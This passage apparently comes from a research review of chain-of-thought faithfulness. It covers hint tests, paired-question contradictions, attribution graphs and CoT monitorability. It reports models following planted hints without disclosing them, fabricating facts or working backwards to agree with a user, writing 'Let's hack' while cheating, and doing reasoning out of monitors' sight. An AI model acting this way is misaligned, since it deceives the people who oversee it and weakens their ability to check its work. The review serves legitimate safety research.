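The order of the sentences made hardly any difference. On MMLU-Pro, the words alone gave more than half of the benefit, and keeping three neighbouring words together closed 63% of the gap between shuffled words and shuffled sentences. Wang and Wei attribute most of the benefit to which words a text contains and which words are next to each other.

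The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations on multiple-choice questions. Removing sentences that stated the answer made almost no difference, and Wikipedia passages on the same topic barely helped. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time. In maths, a solution usually contains the final number, which may help explain why even shuffled words tripled accuracy on MATH-Hard.

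But even three words can carry meaning. "9 eggs left" would survive as a block, and it contains the main intermediate result of the ducks problem. The order of the steps also matters much more when a model writes a solution than when it reads one, because it can't multiply 9 by 2 until it has the 9, but it can read the two results in any order. So the experiment shows only that a model doesn't have to follow a finished argument from beginning to end, not that the meaning of the text is irrelevant.

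Other studies also find that form matters. Pan and colleagues describe research in which models reached correct answers after seeing worked examples with invalid steps, as long as the examples were relevant and coherently arranged. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, found that models solved more GSM8K problems when prompts led them to follow the expected pattern of quantities, operations and results (correlations of 0.75 to 0.92). Some of those prompts came from unrelated tasks, such as questions about sports. An unsuitable prompt could disrupt the pattern and independently lower accuracy.

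### The case against calling it thinking

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) use the maze results in a broader argument. They object to the terms "reasoning trace" and "thinking", and prefer "intermediate tokens". In their view, developers reward models for correct answers without checking the steps, so nothing guarantees that the steps mean what they appear to mean. A model trained on human writing will produce phrases such as "aha" and "wait a minute" whether or not they function as they do for people. DeepSeek's developers described an "aha" in one model's text as a moment of insight, but Kambhampati and colleagues point out that the model's next run differs from the previous one only by that extra token.

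They propose that the text works as an addition to the prompt, which the model has learned to write for itself. Such an addition can make a correct answer more likely without being readable, just as strings of apparent nonsense can make models ignore their safety training. They also cite an experiment in which seeing reasoning text, or a summary of it, made people more likely to accept wrong answers. They advise checking the solution itself rather than judging it by the text before it.

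They accept that the text may sometimes have an interpretable meaning, but say that it doesn't have to and that readers can't rely on it. They also exempt research into how the tokens help the model, citing *Thought Anchors* as an example. But that study complicates their point about "aha". Adding a single token or sentence may be a small change to the input, but sentence 13 in the base-16 problem greatly changed the model's chance of success.

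Kambhampati and colleagues also say that no theory causally connects the meaning of the text to the solution. Prystawski and colleagues offered one for a simple setting, where steps help by linking facts that never appeared together in training. Their models were also small and specially trained, but irrelevant steps didn't help them.

### From mazes to ordinary language

A maze model starts with no knowledge of any token and learns what to do with a log entirely from half a million examples. If the logs are irrelevant in every example, nothing in its training teaches it to use their content. A model trained on web text has already been trained on many calculations that use "9" as a number before it is trained to reason. It is therefore more likely to use the content of its reasoning text, so results from mazes may not apply to it.

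Some of these results do seem to apply to models already trained on ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with one such model, Qwen3-8B, and report largely similar results. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which Llama and Qwen models learned to answer questions from examples with incorrect steps and correct answers, and did better than models that learned from correct steps. In another study, models improved at maths and programming after training on texts with largely incorrect calculations.

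All of these experiments change the training data, as did Ruan and colleagues' control, which separated thoughts from their passages. That control lowered accuracy only a little on competition maths but a lot on GSM8K, so even in training, how much relevant text matters depends on the task.

Changing the text during a test gives stronger evidence that its content matters. Random steps ruined GPT-4's multiplication in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Anwar and colleagues ran a test similar to the maze swap, but without retraining the model on swapped text. They gave it reasoning from a different question, which made its original output much less likely. Unfamiliar combinations of text may explain part of that drop, as they do for handwritten edits.

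The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A model can learn something useful from irrelevant text, such as how long to write or which format to use, and still depend on the content of the text it writes later. This dependence varies even within one response. In the long texts of reasoning models, a change of plan can determine the final answer, while many reflections after the first answer don't change it.

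## Changing the question and checking what the text admits

Another way to test reasoning text, called the hint test, is to change the question rather than the text. The experimenter adds a cue that points to one of the answers, checks whether the model switches to that answer, and reads the new reasoning text to see whether it mentions the cue.

Suppose a model is asked which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn or (D) Neptune. It answers B, which is right. The experimenter then repeats the question with a sentence added at the top: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." This time the model writes that the giant planets spin fastest, that Saturn is the least dense of them and that its spin visibly flattens it. It answers C and never mentions the professor. Only the added sentence differs between the two prompts, so it probably caused the change, but a reader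 couldn't learn that from the model's reasoning.

The usual score is the disclosure rate, which many papers simply call faithfulness:

disclosure rate = (answers that moved to the hinted option and whose text discloses the hint) / (all answers that moved to the hinted option)

Suppose the experimenter tries 100 questions. On 10, the model had already chosen the hinted option. On 55 it keeps an unhinted answer, on 5 it switches to a different unhinted answer, and on 30 it switches to the hinted one. Only the 30 count, because nothing shows that the hint affected the others. If the model discloses the hint in 12 of those 30 texts, the disclosure rate is 40%.

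A few of the 30 may be accidents. Models sometimes change their answers for no obvious reason, and if one lands on the hinted option by chance, the text shouldn't mention the hint. If 3 of the undisclosed cases were accidents, the true disclosure rate would be 12 out of 27, or 44%.

### From GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one version. The researchers reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models learned this pattern and often chose that letter when it was wrong, arguing for it in detail. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, but the texts did not mention the pattern. A pattern in the order of options is harder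 to report than a sentence about a professor because the model must recognise the pattern before describing it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planting six types of hint in questions from MMLU and GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The texts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than the ones that disclosed it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised disclosure a little, then stopped helping. Models that learned through such training to exploit hints for reward disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time.

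Ordinary chat models mentioned hints even less often. Barez and colleagues cite another team's test in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, only 7%. The 59% is the second figure for DeepSeek-R1, and later work produced others.

### Twelve open models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the largest replication on models with downloadable weights. Twelve models from nine developers, with 7 to 685 billion parameters where disclosed, answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. They answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. The table covers the five hints that consisted of added text. Its last two columns give disclosure rates under two ways of scoring the same reasoning texts.

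| Hint | Answers that moved to it | Disclosed, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's metadata gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
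| Someone got this option from the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. OLMo-3.1-32B and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 81.0% and 56.3%.

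Models were worst at disclosing the two hints that apply social pressure, although Young had expected them to be worst with subtle hints, such as the metadata tag. Young suggests that admitting deference may conflict with training to reason independently, while safety training may encourage models to remark on cheating. The wording could also explain some of the difference, because the hint about the answer key included an instruction to use the information, which practically invites a response.

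Chance may also explain part of the low figure for the earlier-conversation hint, which moved only 11% of answers. The sixth hint, which put the wrong option first in the list, produced 186 moves. If chance produced that many moves for every hint, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 moves towards the supposed earlier answer, but only 6% of the 3,232 moves towards the stolen answer.

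Young also searched for keywords separately in the reasoning text and in the reply that follows it. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, but the cause may simply be that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room to explain how the model chose it. Either way, a user who sees only the reply will miss most of the disclosures.

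### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

In the planet example, the model might have written "The professor suggests C, but let me check", followed by the same argument about Saturn. This text mentions the hint but presents the argument as the reason for the answer. Whether it counts as disclosure depends on the scoring rule.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three rules on the 10,276 cases. The first looked for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", and gave an overall rate of 74.4%. The second passed any text without a match to a panel of three language models, and gave 82.6%. Under the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, which gave 69.7%. (The published breakdown by type of hint implies about 82% for the first rule, not 74.4%, so the comparison between the other two is safer.)

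The two methods disagree much more on individual hints than the totals suggest. For the professor hint, the second rule found disclosure in 883 texts where Claude Sonnet 4 found none, while Claude found it in only 2 where the rule did not. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude did not classify the text as presenting the professor's opinion as a reason. For the metadata tag, Claude found disclosure more often than the rule did, presumably because it recognised descriptions of the tag that contained none of the listed words.

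The rule also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve under the second rule, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude's, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two rules, which is hard to reconcile with these changes.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the second rule and 74.8% under Claude's, compared with 39% in the experiment by Chen, Benton and colleagues. Scoring can't explain all of that gap, since Chen, Benton and colleagues also used a Claude model as the judge. Young's hints were more explicit, and the provider may have updated DeepSeek-R1 between the two experiments. The difference between the papers is therefore no evidence that models have become more open about hints.

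Which rule is better depends on how the reader uses the text. A mention of the hint is enough for someone who wants a warning that something in the prompt might have swayed the model. Someone who treats the text as an explanation needs it to describe the hint's actual role, but the judge can assess only the role that the text describes. If the model wrote that it had ignored the professor when it had not, a keyword search would still count this as disclosure.

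### Counting answers that never moved

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower rate than Young's. It tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on MMLU questions. The main experiment used two hints: a tag that marked a wrong option as verified, and a remark that a user who is usually right believed that option was correct. With an ordinary request to think step by step, the models acknowledged the hint in 20.7% of trials, with GPT-5.2 at 2.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48.5%.

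The denominator of Mehta's rate includes trials in which the hint did not change the answer, which Young's formula excludes. In one trial, the question was what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and did not mention the tag. Mehta counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint, but a model that disregards a false tag has arguably left nothing important out of its explanation. Across the main experiment, the models chose the hinted option in only 22% of trials.

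The two studies can be compared by the share of all trials with a hint in which a model gave the hinted answer without disclosing the hint. In Mehta's two conditions without an instruction to report hints, this happened in 382 of 3,819 trials, or 10%. In Young's data, with Claude as the judge, it happened in 3,115 of 29,880, also about 10%. The headline rates of 20.7% and 69.7% are therefore compatible with similar amounts of undisclosed influence. The match is partly luck, because the models and hints differed. Mehta also had no answers without hints for comparison, so some of the 382 may be ordinary mistakes.

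The 20.7% figure also depends on which models were tested. In a later experiment on a subset of them, the acknowledgement rate for the same two kinds of hint was about twice as high.

| Hint in the later experiment | Acknowledged | Model chose the hinted option |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook gives this answer | 71.8% | 40.9% |
| An expert marked this answer | 56.4% | 14.5% |
| 87% of people chose this answer | 54.5% | 9.1% |
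| A user who is usually right believes it | 43.6% | 45.5% |
| A tag marks it as verified | 40.0% | 15.5% |
| A system message confirms it | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| A label expresses high confidence in it | 36.4% | 11.8% |

Mehta concludes that models follow appeals to a user's opinion most often and acknowledge them least. The table supports the first claim but not the second, because the models acknowledged three other hints less often.

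After each answer in the main experiment, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In the ordinary condition, the models said they had noticed the hint in 99.4% of their replies. Mehta takes this as proof that they had deliberately left the hint out of their reasoning text. But the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could find the hint by rereading, whatever role the hint had played in its answer. Mehta accepts that being asked about hints may have prompted the models to report them.

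An obvious remedy is to ask models in advance to disclose hints. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference to how often they acknowledged hints. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised acknowledgement to 100% in the main experiment and to 85–90% in a later one. However, models with this instruction also seemed to report hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. The keyword search probably inflates that figure, since "I don't notice any hints" contains two of the keywords. In another experiment, accuracy was lower with the instruction (27.7% instead of 43.6%), and models chose the hinted option more often (53.2% of the time instead of 29.5%). Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so harder questions may explain part of the change, but drawing a model's attention to a false hint could plausibly make the hint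 more persuasive.

### An omission is not a false statement

In the planet example, the facts the model gave about Saturn are all true. Saturn is the least dense of the giant planets, and its rotation flattens it. But the model's conclusion is wrong, and its text doesn't mention the professor's remark. The hint test can't show whether the argument about Saturn affected the answer. The remark may have led the model straight to C, and the argument may have had no effect. Or the remark may have led the model to think about Saturn, which then led it to C.

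*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tries to tell these cases apart. Zaman and Srivastava first ran an ordinary hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the relevant texts did not disclose the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with a text written when the hint was present. In the planet example, the model would see the plain question followed by the argument for Saturn. If C becomes more likely than it was with the original text, some of the professor's influence passes through the argument.

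For the professor hint, the effect was above zero for every small model and task, even though these texts did not disclose the hint. So the texts did influence the answers, but a text can pass on influence without containing a genuine argument. Some reasoning texts state the answer, and a bare "so the answer is C" would also make C more likely.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models leave hints out because a text can't include everything. They generated 128 texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would disclose the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% at k = 16 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With a metadata tag, or black squares marking the suggested option, generating more texts made little difference to the chance for any of the three.

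They read the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since the model can evidently report the professor's influence and often doesn't. But like pass@k, this measure can be high even if single attempts seldom succeed. A model that disclosed the hint in only 13% of texts would reach 89% at k = 16, but a user normally sees only one text. The flat results for the other hints are more informative, because they suggest that the model almost never discloses some influences.

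The language model that judged disclosure in this study was unreliable. Only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real, and it missed 69% of the real ones. The researchers repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

They conclude that the hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence. This is useful to know, but a low reporting rate does not mean that what the model wrote was false or had no effect on its answers.

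### Contradictions without a planted hint

Hint tests are also artificial, since few users begin a question with a fake answer key. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden influences in plainly worded questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that made the same comparison in opposite orders, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes and to the other is no.

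In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. For the reverse question, it wrote that the two places are too far apart for "south" to mean anything, and answered no again. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%. Each text seems reasonable alone, but the model dropped the hemisphere comparison when it would have led to a yes.

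The researchers generated ten answers to each question and called a pair unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, for example with ten correct answers to one and five to the other. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5% across all questions of that kind, and it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

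By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking, had 2 unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. A version of the same model had disclosed planted hints only a quarter of the time. The results are compatible because Arcuschin and colleagues report large, systematic contradictions as a share of all pairs, while a disclosure rate is a share of only the answers that a hint changed.

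For eight of the models with low rates, the researchers collected many more answers per question, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions. The rest were probably flukes. More thinking did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often with a limit of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024, because it made up reasons to answer some questions it had declined at the lower limit for lack of information.

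In many of the unfaithful pairs, the model altered facts. For example, it would give a film different release dates in the two texts, each supporting the same answer. At least one of those dates is false, so these texts do more than omit something. But the model may still have used the false date to reach its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question might change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts might then determine the answer.

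They think it more likely that the model leans towards an answer first and finds reasons afterwards. The changes in fact and argument consistently favour the same answer, and evidence from inside the network, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that part of the lean exists before the model starts to write. The pairs do establish that a model can produce a plausible text for each of two incompatible answers, and that nobody could detect the problem by reading only one of them.

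The researchers found a different failure in hard maths problems. Models sometimes used an illogical step to reach a correct answer and presented the reasoning as a proof. When asked about the same step in a separate conversation, the models classified it as illogical.

### Whether the text can inform without explaining

Barez and colleagues draw on many of these results to argue that reasoning text is not an explanation of a model's behaviour. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using reasoning text treat it as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems and 16 of 42 on medicine. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they worry that people will trust plausible accounts when they shouldn't.

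They set three requirements for a faithful text: its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on those steps, and the text must include all the relevant causes. The text about Saturn fails the first because its conclusion doesn't follow, and the third because it omits the professor. It might meet the second. Much of the disagreement with Zaman and Srivastava comes from the third requirement, which makes omitting a relevant cause unfaithful by definition. The first is also stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which allows a bad argument to be a faithful record of how a model reached a bad answer.

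Besides omissions, they describe texts in which a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong answer, so the model must have obtained the 13 some other way.

Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text isn't sufficient evidence of how a model reached its answer, and that researchers should confirm the text's account with causal tests. The hint tests support this well. If a model can follow a hint without mentioning it, a factor's absence from the text is poor evidence that the factor had no influence. Barez and colleagues don't want people to stop using reasoning text, though, and they accept that it can help a doctor check a diagnosis even if the model reached the diagnosis by another route.

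METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, replied in August 2025 that reasoning text can be highly informative even if it fails such tests. Most planted hints are so easy to use that a model needs no written working, for example to copy a C. METR therefore examined clues that models could use only with the help of reasoning text. METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) states that the text then almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using a clue. Monitors were also more reliable at detecting complex reasoning than simple reasoning.

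Suppose the prompt about planets had contained a coded message instead of the professor's opinion, and decoding it took several steps of arithmetic. A model that couldn't do those steps without writing would have to put at least some of them in its text. It could still not mention that it was using the message, but a monitor could recognise the arithmetic, which has nothing to do with planets.

METR's result shows that a monitor can usually detect the use of a difficult clue, but not that the text lists every influence on the answer or that each written step mattered. The results that Barez and colleagues rely on mostly concern influences that a model can follow without written reasoning, such as a suggested answer or the order of the options. Both sides can therefore be right about their own cases, and which result matters more depends on which risks concern the reader. A model may well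 need written steps to plan how to cheat on a complicated programming task, but it doesn't need them to agree with a user's mistaken opinion or to act on a prejudice about a patient or a job applicant.

Which of the two kinds a case belongs to can also depend on the model. OpenAI researchers found that base models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing, so a clue that forces one model to write out its working may not force a stronger one to.

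## Comparing the text with computation inside the model

Most experiments on hints and edited texts change what goes into the network and compare what comes out, without examining the computation in between. Anyone with a copy of a model can also record its activations (the numbers that each layer computes) and look there for the steps that the text describes. If a model writes that Janet uses 7 eggs, some part of the network probably represents a 7 at about that point. Finding that part is hard because a single activation rarely represents a single idea.

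### Probes

Probes, like the one that Ri and colleagues used to predict refusals, are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has worked out Janet's earnings before it writes anything. The researcher collects the activations a at the last token of thousands of similar questions, then fits weights w and a constant b so that

w · a + b

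is positive when the correct answer is above 10 dollars and negative when it isn't. If this also works on new questions, the activations contain information about the answer.

The model may not use the information that a probe finds. Because the question determines the answer, a complex enough probe could do the subtraction itself. This is one reason researchers usually keep probes as simple as the formula above. A stronger test of whether the model uses the information is to shift the activations in the direction w and see whether the model's answer shifts too. Probes are also limited to finding what the researcher thought to look for.

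### Features and attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders, which Venhoff and colleagues used to sort sentences into clusters, don't need a list of facts to look for. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, describe how they work. The autoencoder approximates the activations x for one token as

x ≈ Wz + b

where z is a very long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, given by a column of W. In the version that Cheng and colleagues use, the autoencoder keeps only the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. People then name each feature after the tokens where it is strongest, for example "numbers ending in 5".

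An attribution graph shows how features contribute to one another and to the model's output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model. They trained a substitute for part of the network, built from features, and ran it on one prompt at a time. For each active feature, they calculated how much it contributed to later features and to the next token. They kept only the strongest contributions, which left a graph leading from the words of the prompt to the output. They then suppressed some of the features in the real model to check whether its output changed as the graph implied.

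One of their prompts was the sum 36 + 59. The graph shows two routes working in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together these are enough, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

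Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them in a single run. This case shows that a model can describe a correct, ordinary method for a calculation that it did another way, and that a reader who saw only the answer and the explanation would have no reason to doubt the explanation. It does not show that reasoning text written before an answer is false, because the model gave this explanation after the answer.

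### Three pieces of reasoning about the same kind of sum

Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning text that the model wrote before its answer. In the simplest case, the model had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the square root is 0.8, which agrees with the computation in the graph, where features that take the square root of 64 lead to that 0.8.

In another case, they replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't work out in a few tokens. It wrote down a value anyway, as if it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph shows no sign of a calculation that could have produced the value. The researchers call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, because the model wrote without regard to whether the value was true.

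The last case used the same cosine, but the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine is about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. (The real value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.) In the graph, the 0.8 depends on the user's 4 and on the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards to find a value that would give the user's answer.

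A hint test would have shown that the answer moved to 4 and that the text did not give the user's remark as a reason, but it could not have shown where the remark influenced the calculation. The graph shows that the influence entered at the 0.8, which the text gives as the cosine. The model may still have carried out the last two steps as written, since 5 × 0.8 is 4 and it could have read the 0.8 back from its own text.

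### How much the tools recover

These three texts show that each kind of case exists, but not how common each one is. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also hold fixed which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point, so they leave out the computation that selects those tokens. The features don't capture all of the activations, and the graphs include the remainder only as unexplained error.

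Positive findings are therefore more reliable than negative ones. In the backwards case, the researchers could point to a path from the user's 4 to the 0.8 and test it by suppressing features. In the invented case, they relied on not finding a calculation, which could have been in the part that the graph misses. The risk is small here because the model would have had to find the cosine of a five-digit number in a single run. For an ordinary step in an argument, failing to find it inside the network would be much weaker evidence that the model hadn't carried it out.

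The prompts were also short. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, and a separate graph describes the prediction of each one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from many AI companies and institutes. They expect that such methods will need further breakthroughs to become reliable tools for overseeing AI agents. More modestly, they propose checking whether the tokens that a reader of the text considers important also stand out in the activations.

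### Features with thinking on and off

Researchers can also compare activations over many texts without tracing any single calculation. Cheng and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts. They ran it on 103,000 maths problems in two modes, with its usual reasoning and with an empty reasoning block. They then trained one autoencoder for each mode on activations from a middle layer. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, and by the end of training, 20 could be active at a time.

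Cheng and colleagues then picked the 20 features with the highest total strength in each mode and measured their strength on three sets of competition problems of increasing difficulty. With thinking on, the average strength was about 9 and the strongest feature reached about 75. With thinking off, the average was about 11.7 and the strongest feature reached about 60. They conclude that the model relies on a few intense features when it thinks and on a larger number of features when it answers directly.

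Two features account for most of this pattern, contributing about 75 and 53 of the total of 180 (an average of 9 across 20 features). The difference between the modes is also clearer on easy problems than on hard ones. The table shows what share of the 100 strongest activations came from the leading feature.

| Problems | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82% | 37% |
| Medium | 96% | 83% |
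| Hard | 100% | 100% |

Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the model computes in a stable way with thinking on and an adaptive way with thinking off. But on the hardest problems, a single feature supplied all 100 activations in both modes. The two autoencoders were also trained on different texts with different settings, so their features have no common scale, and part of the difference may come from the autoencoders. The comparison also doesn't separate written reasoning from no written reasoning, because the model still writes out a solution with thinking off, and in other models such solutions contain much reasoning.

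To test whether the leading features matter, Cheng and colleagues reduced their strengths by 10% to 100% while the model was reasoning. Suppressing any of the top three damaged the mathematical notation and the formatting of the final answer. Suppressing one of them, feature 28634, also made the model write longer, more repetitive texts with more remarks about its own progress. The researchers infer that reasoning and formatting share features. However, the model may need the features with the highest total strength for almost any mathematical writing. If so, suppressing them would garble the text even if they had no role in reasoning.

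### Text a model needs and text it tends to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. If a task is hard enough, the model can't finish it without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, which it can answer in a single run, it may write out its reasoning only because it tends to.

A model has to write down intermediate results during a long step-by-step calculation because transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all leading models, have a fixed number of layers. Only a written token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Suppose a network has 80 layers and a calculation takes 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before and uses at least one layer. The network can do at most 80 steps before it has to write something down, so it must write at least twice before it finishes.

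Korbak and colleagues conclude that for tasks with enough dependent steps, the text must contain information that the model uses. They add that people can understand the text by default, because training on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary sense. The text may still leave out something relevant. A model could write out a harmless part of the task and do the suspicious part internally, if that part were short enough. A dangerous action might also need very little reasoning.

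The propensity of models to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to has helped with monitoring. Models that cheat during training or manipulate data have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning, though they may not have needed to write either phrase. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from necessity. A propensity is easier to lose than a necessity. A penalty on long texts could lead a model to leave out steps, and information that the text is monitored might lead it to leave out certain things. Even training that rewards only the final reply could change the reasoning text, because the same parameters produce both.

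In these terms, GPT-4 needed its steps for long multiplication but only tended to write them for most grade-school problems. Korbak and colleagues point out that the usual tests of faithfulness mostly use simple questions and don't distinguish steps a model needs from steps it only tends to write. A model that mentions a hint in such a test may therefore be able to use the hint without mentioning it.

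### Reasoning without writing

As models improve, they can do internally some of the reasoning they once had to write out. In their November 2026 study, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers linked lower perplexity in base models to better unwritten reasoning, and found that some changes to a network's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning.

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits. A model with a cross-entropy of 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, so its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is plausibly linked to unwritten reasoning, because people often leave out their working when they write. To predict the 95 on a web page that contains only "36 + 59 = 95", a model has to do the sum in one run, and lowering perplexity means getting more such tokens right.

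*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) presents further evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without written reasoning. The post calls on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their models, as OpenAI has done. The correlation does not establish causation, because models with lower perplexity usually also have more parameters or more training, either of which could improve unwritten reasoning.

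Architecture can affect the limit more directly. In a technique called recurrent depth, the model runs the same layers several times before producing a token. If the 80-layer network went through its layers four times, it would have room for 320 dependent steps and could finish the 200-step calculation without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that models of this kind might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. In September 2026, Kahn covered reports that OpenAI had adopted the technique in its Astra model (*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

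*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, measures how much reasoning models can do without writing it down. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

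Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are for people. They don't translate directly into a number of steps inside the network, since a student may spend most of the 40 minutes on approaches that fail, while a model may recognise the right one at once. Even so, the result greatly widens the range of problems for which a leading model might not need to write out its working. Much of the evidence that models depend on their text, such as GPT-4's failures at multiplication, comes from models that could do far less without it.

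Models are also gaining some control over what they write in their reasoning text.

### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

To find out what a model can do without written reasoning, researchers have to prevent it from writing any, and most studies of written reasoning have not done so. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons between answers with reasoning and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. The researchers who ran those comparisons may have asked for the answer alone, but the model could ignore the request.

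The researchers tested 36 models in three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, they asked it for only the final answer (a requested answer). In the third, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens (a forced answer). The gain from written reasoning is the accuracy with reasoning minus the accuracy without it, so it depends on whether they subtract the accuracy of requested or forced answers.

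In one example, a Qwen3 model was asked for only the answer to a MATH-500 problem about dividing by a fraction. It began "To divide by a fraction, you multiply by its reciprocal" and went on for 84 tokens. When it was forced to answer, it gave an unfinished product, which was wrong.

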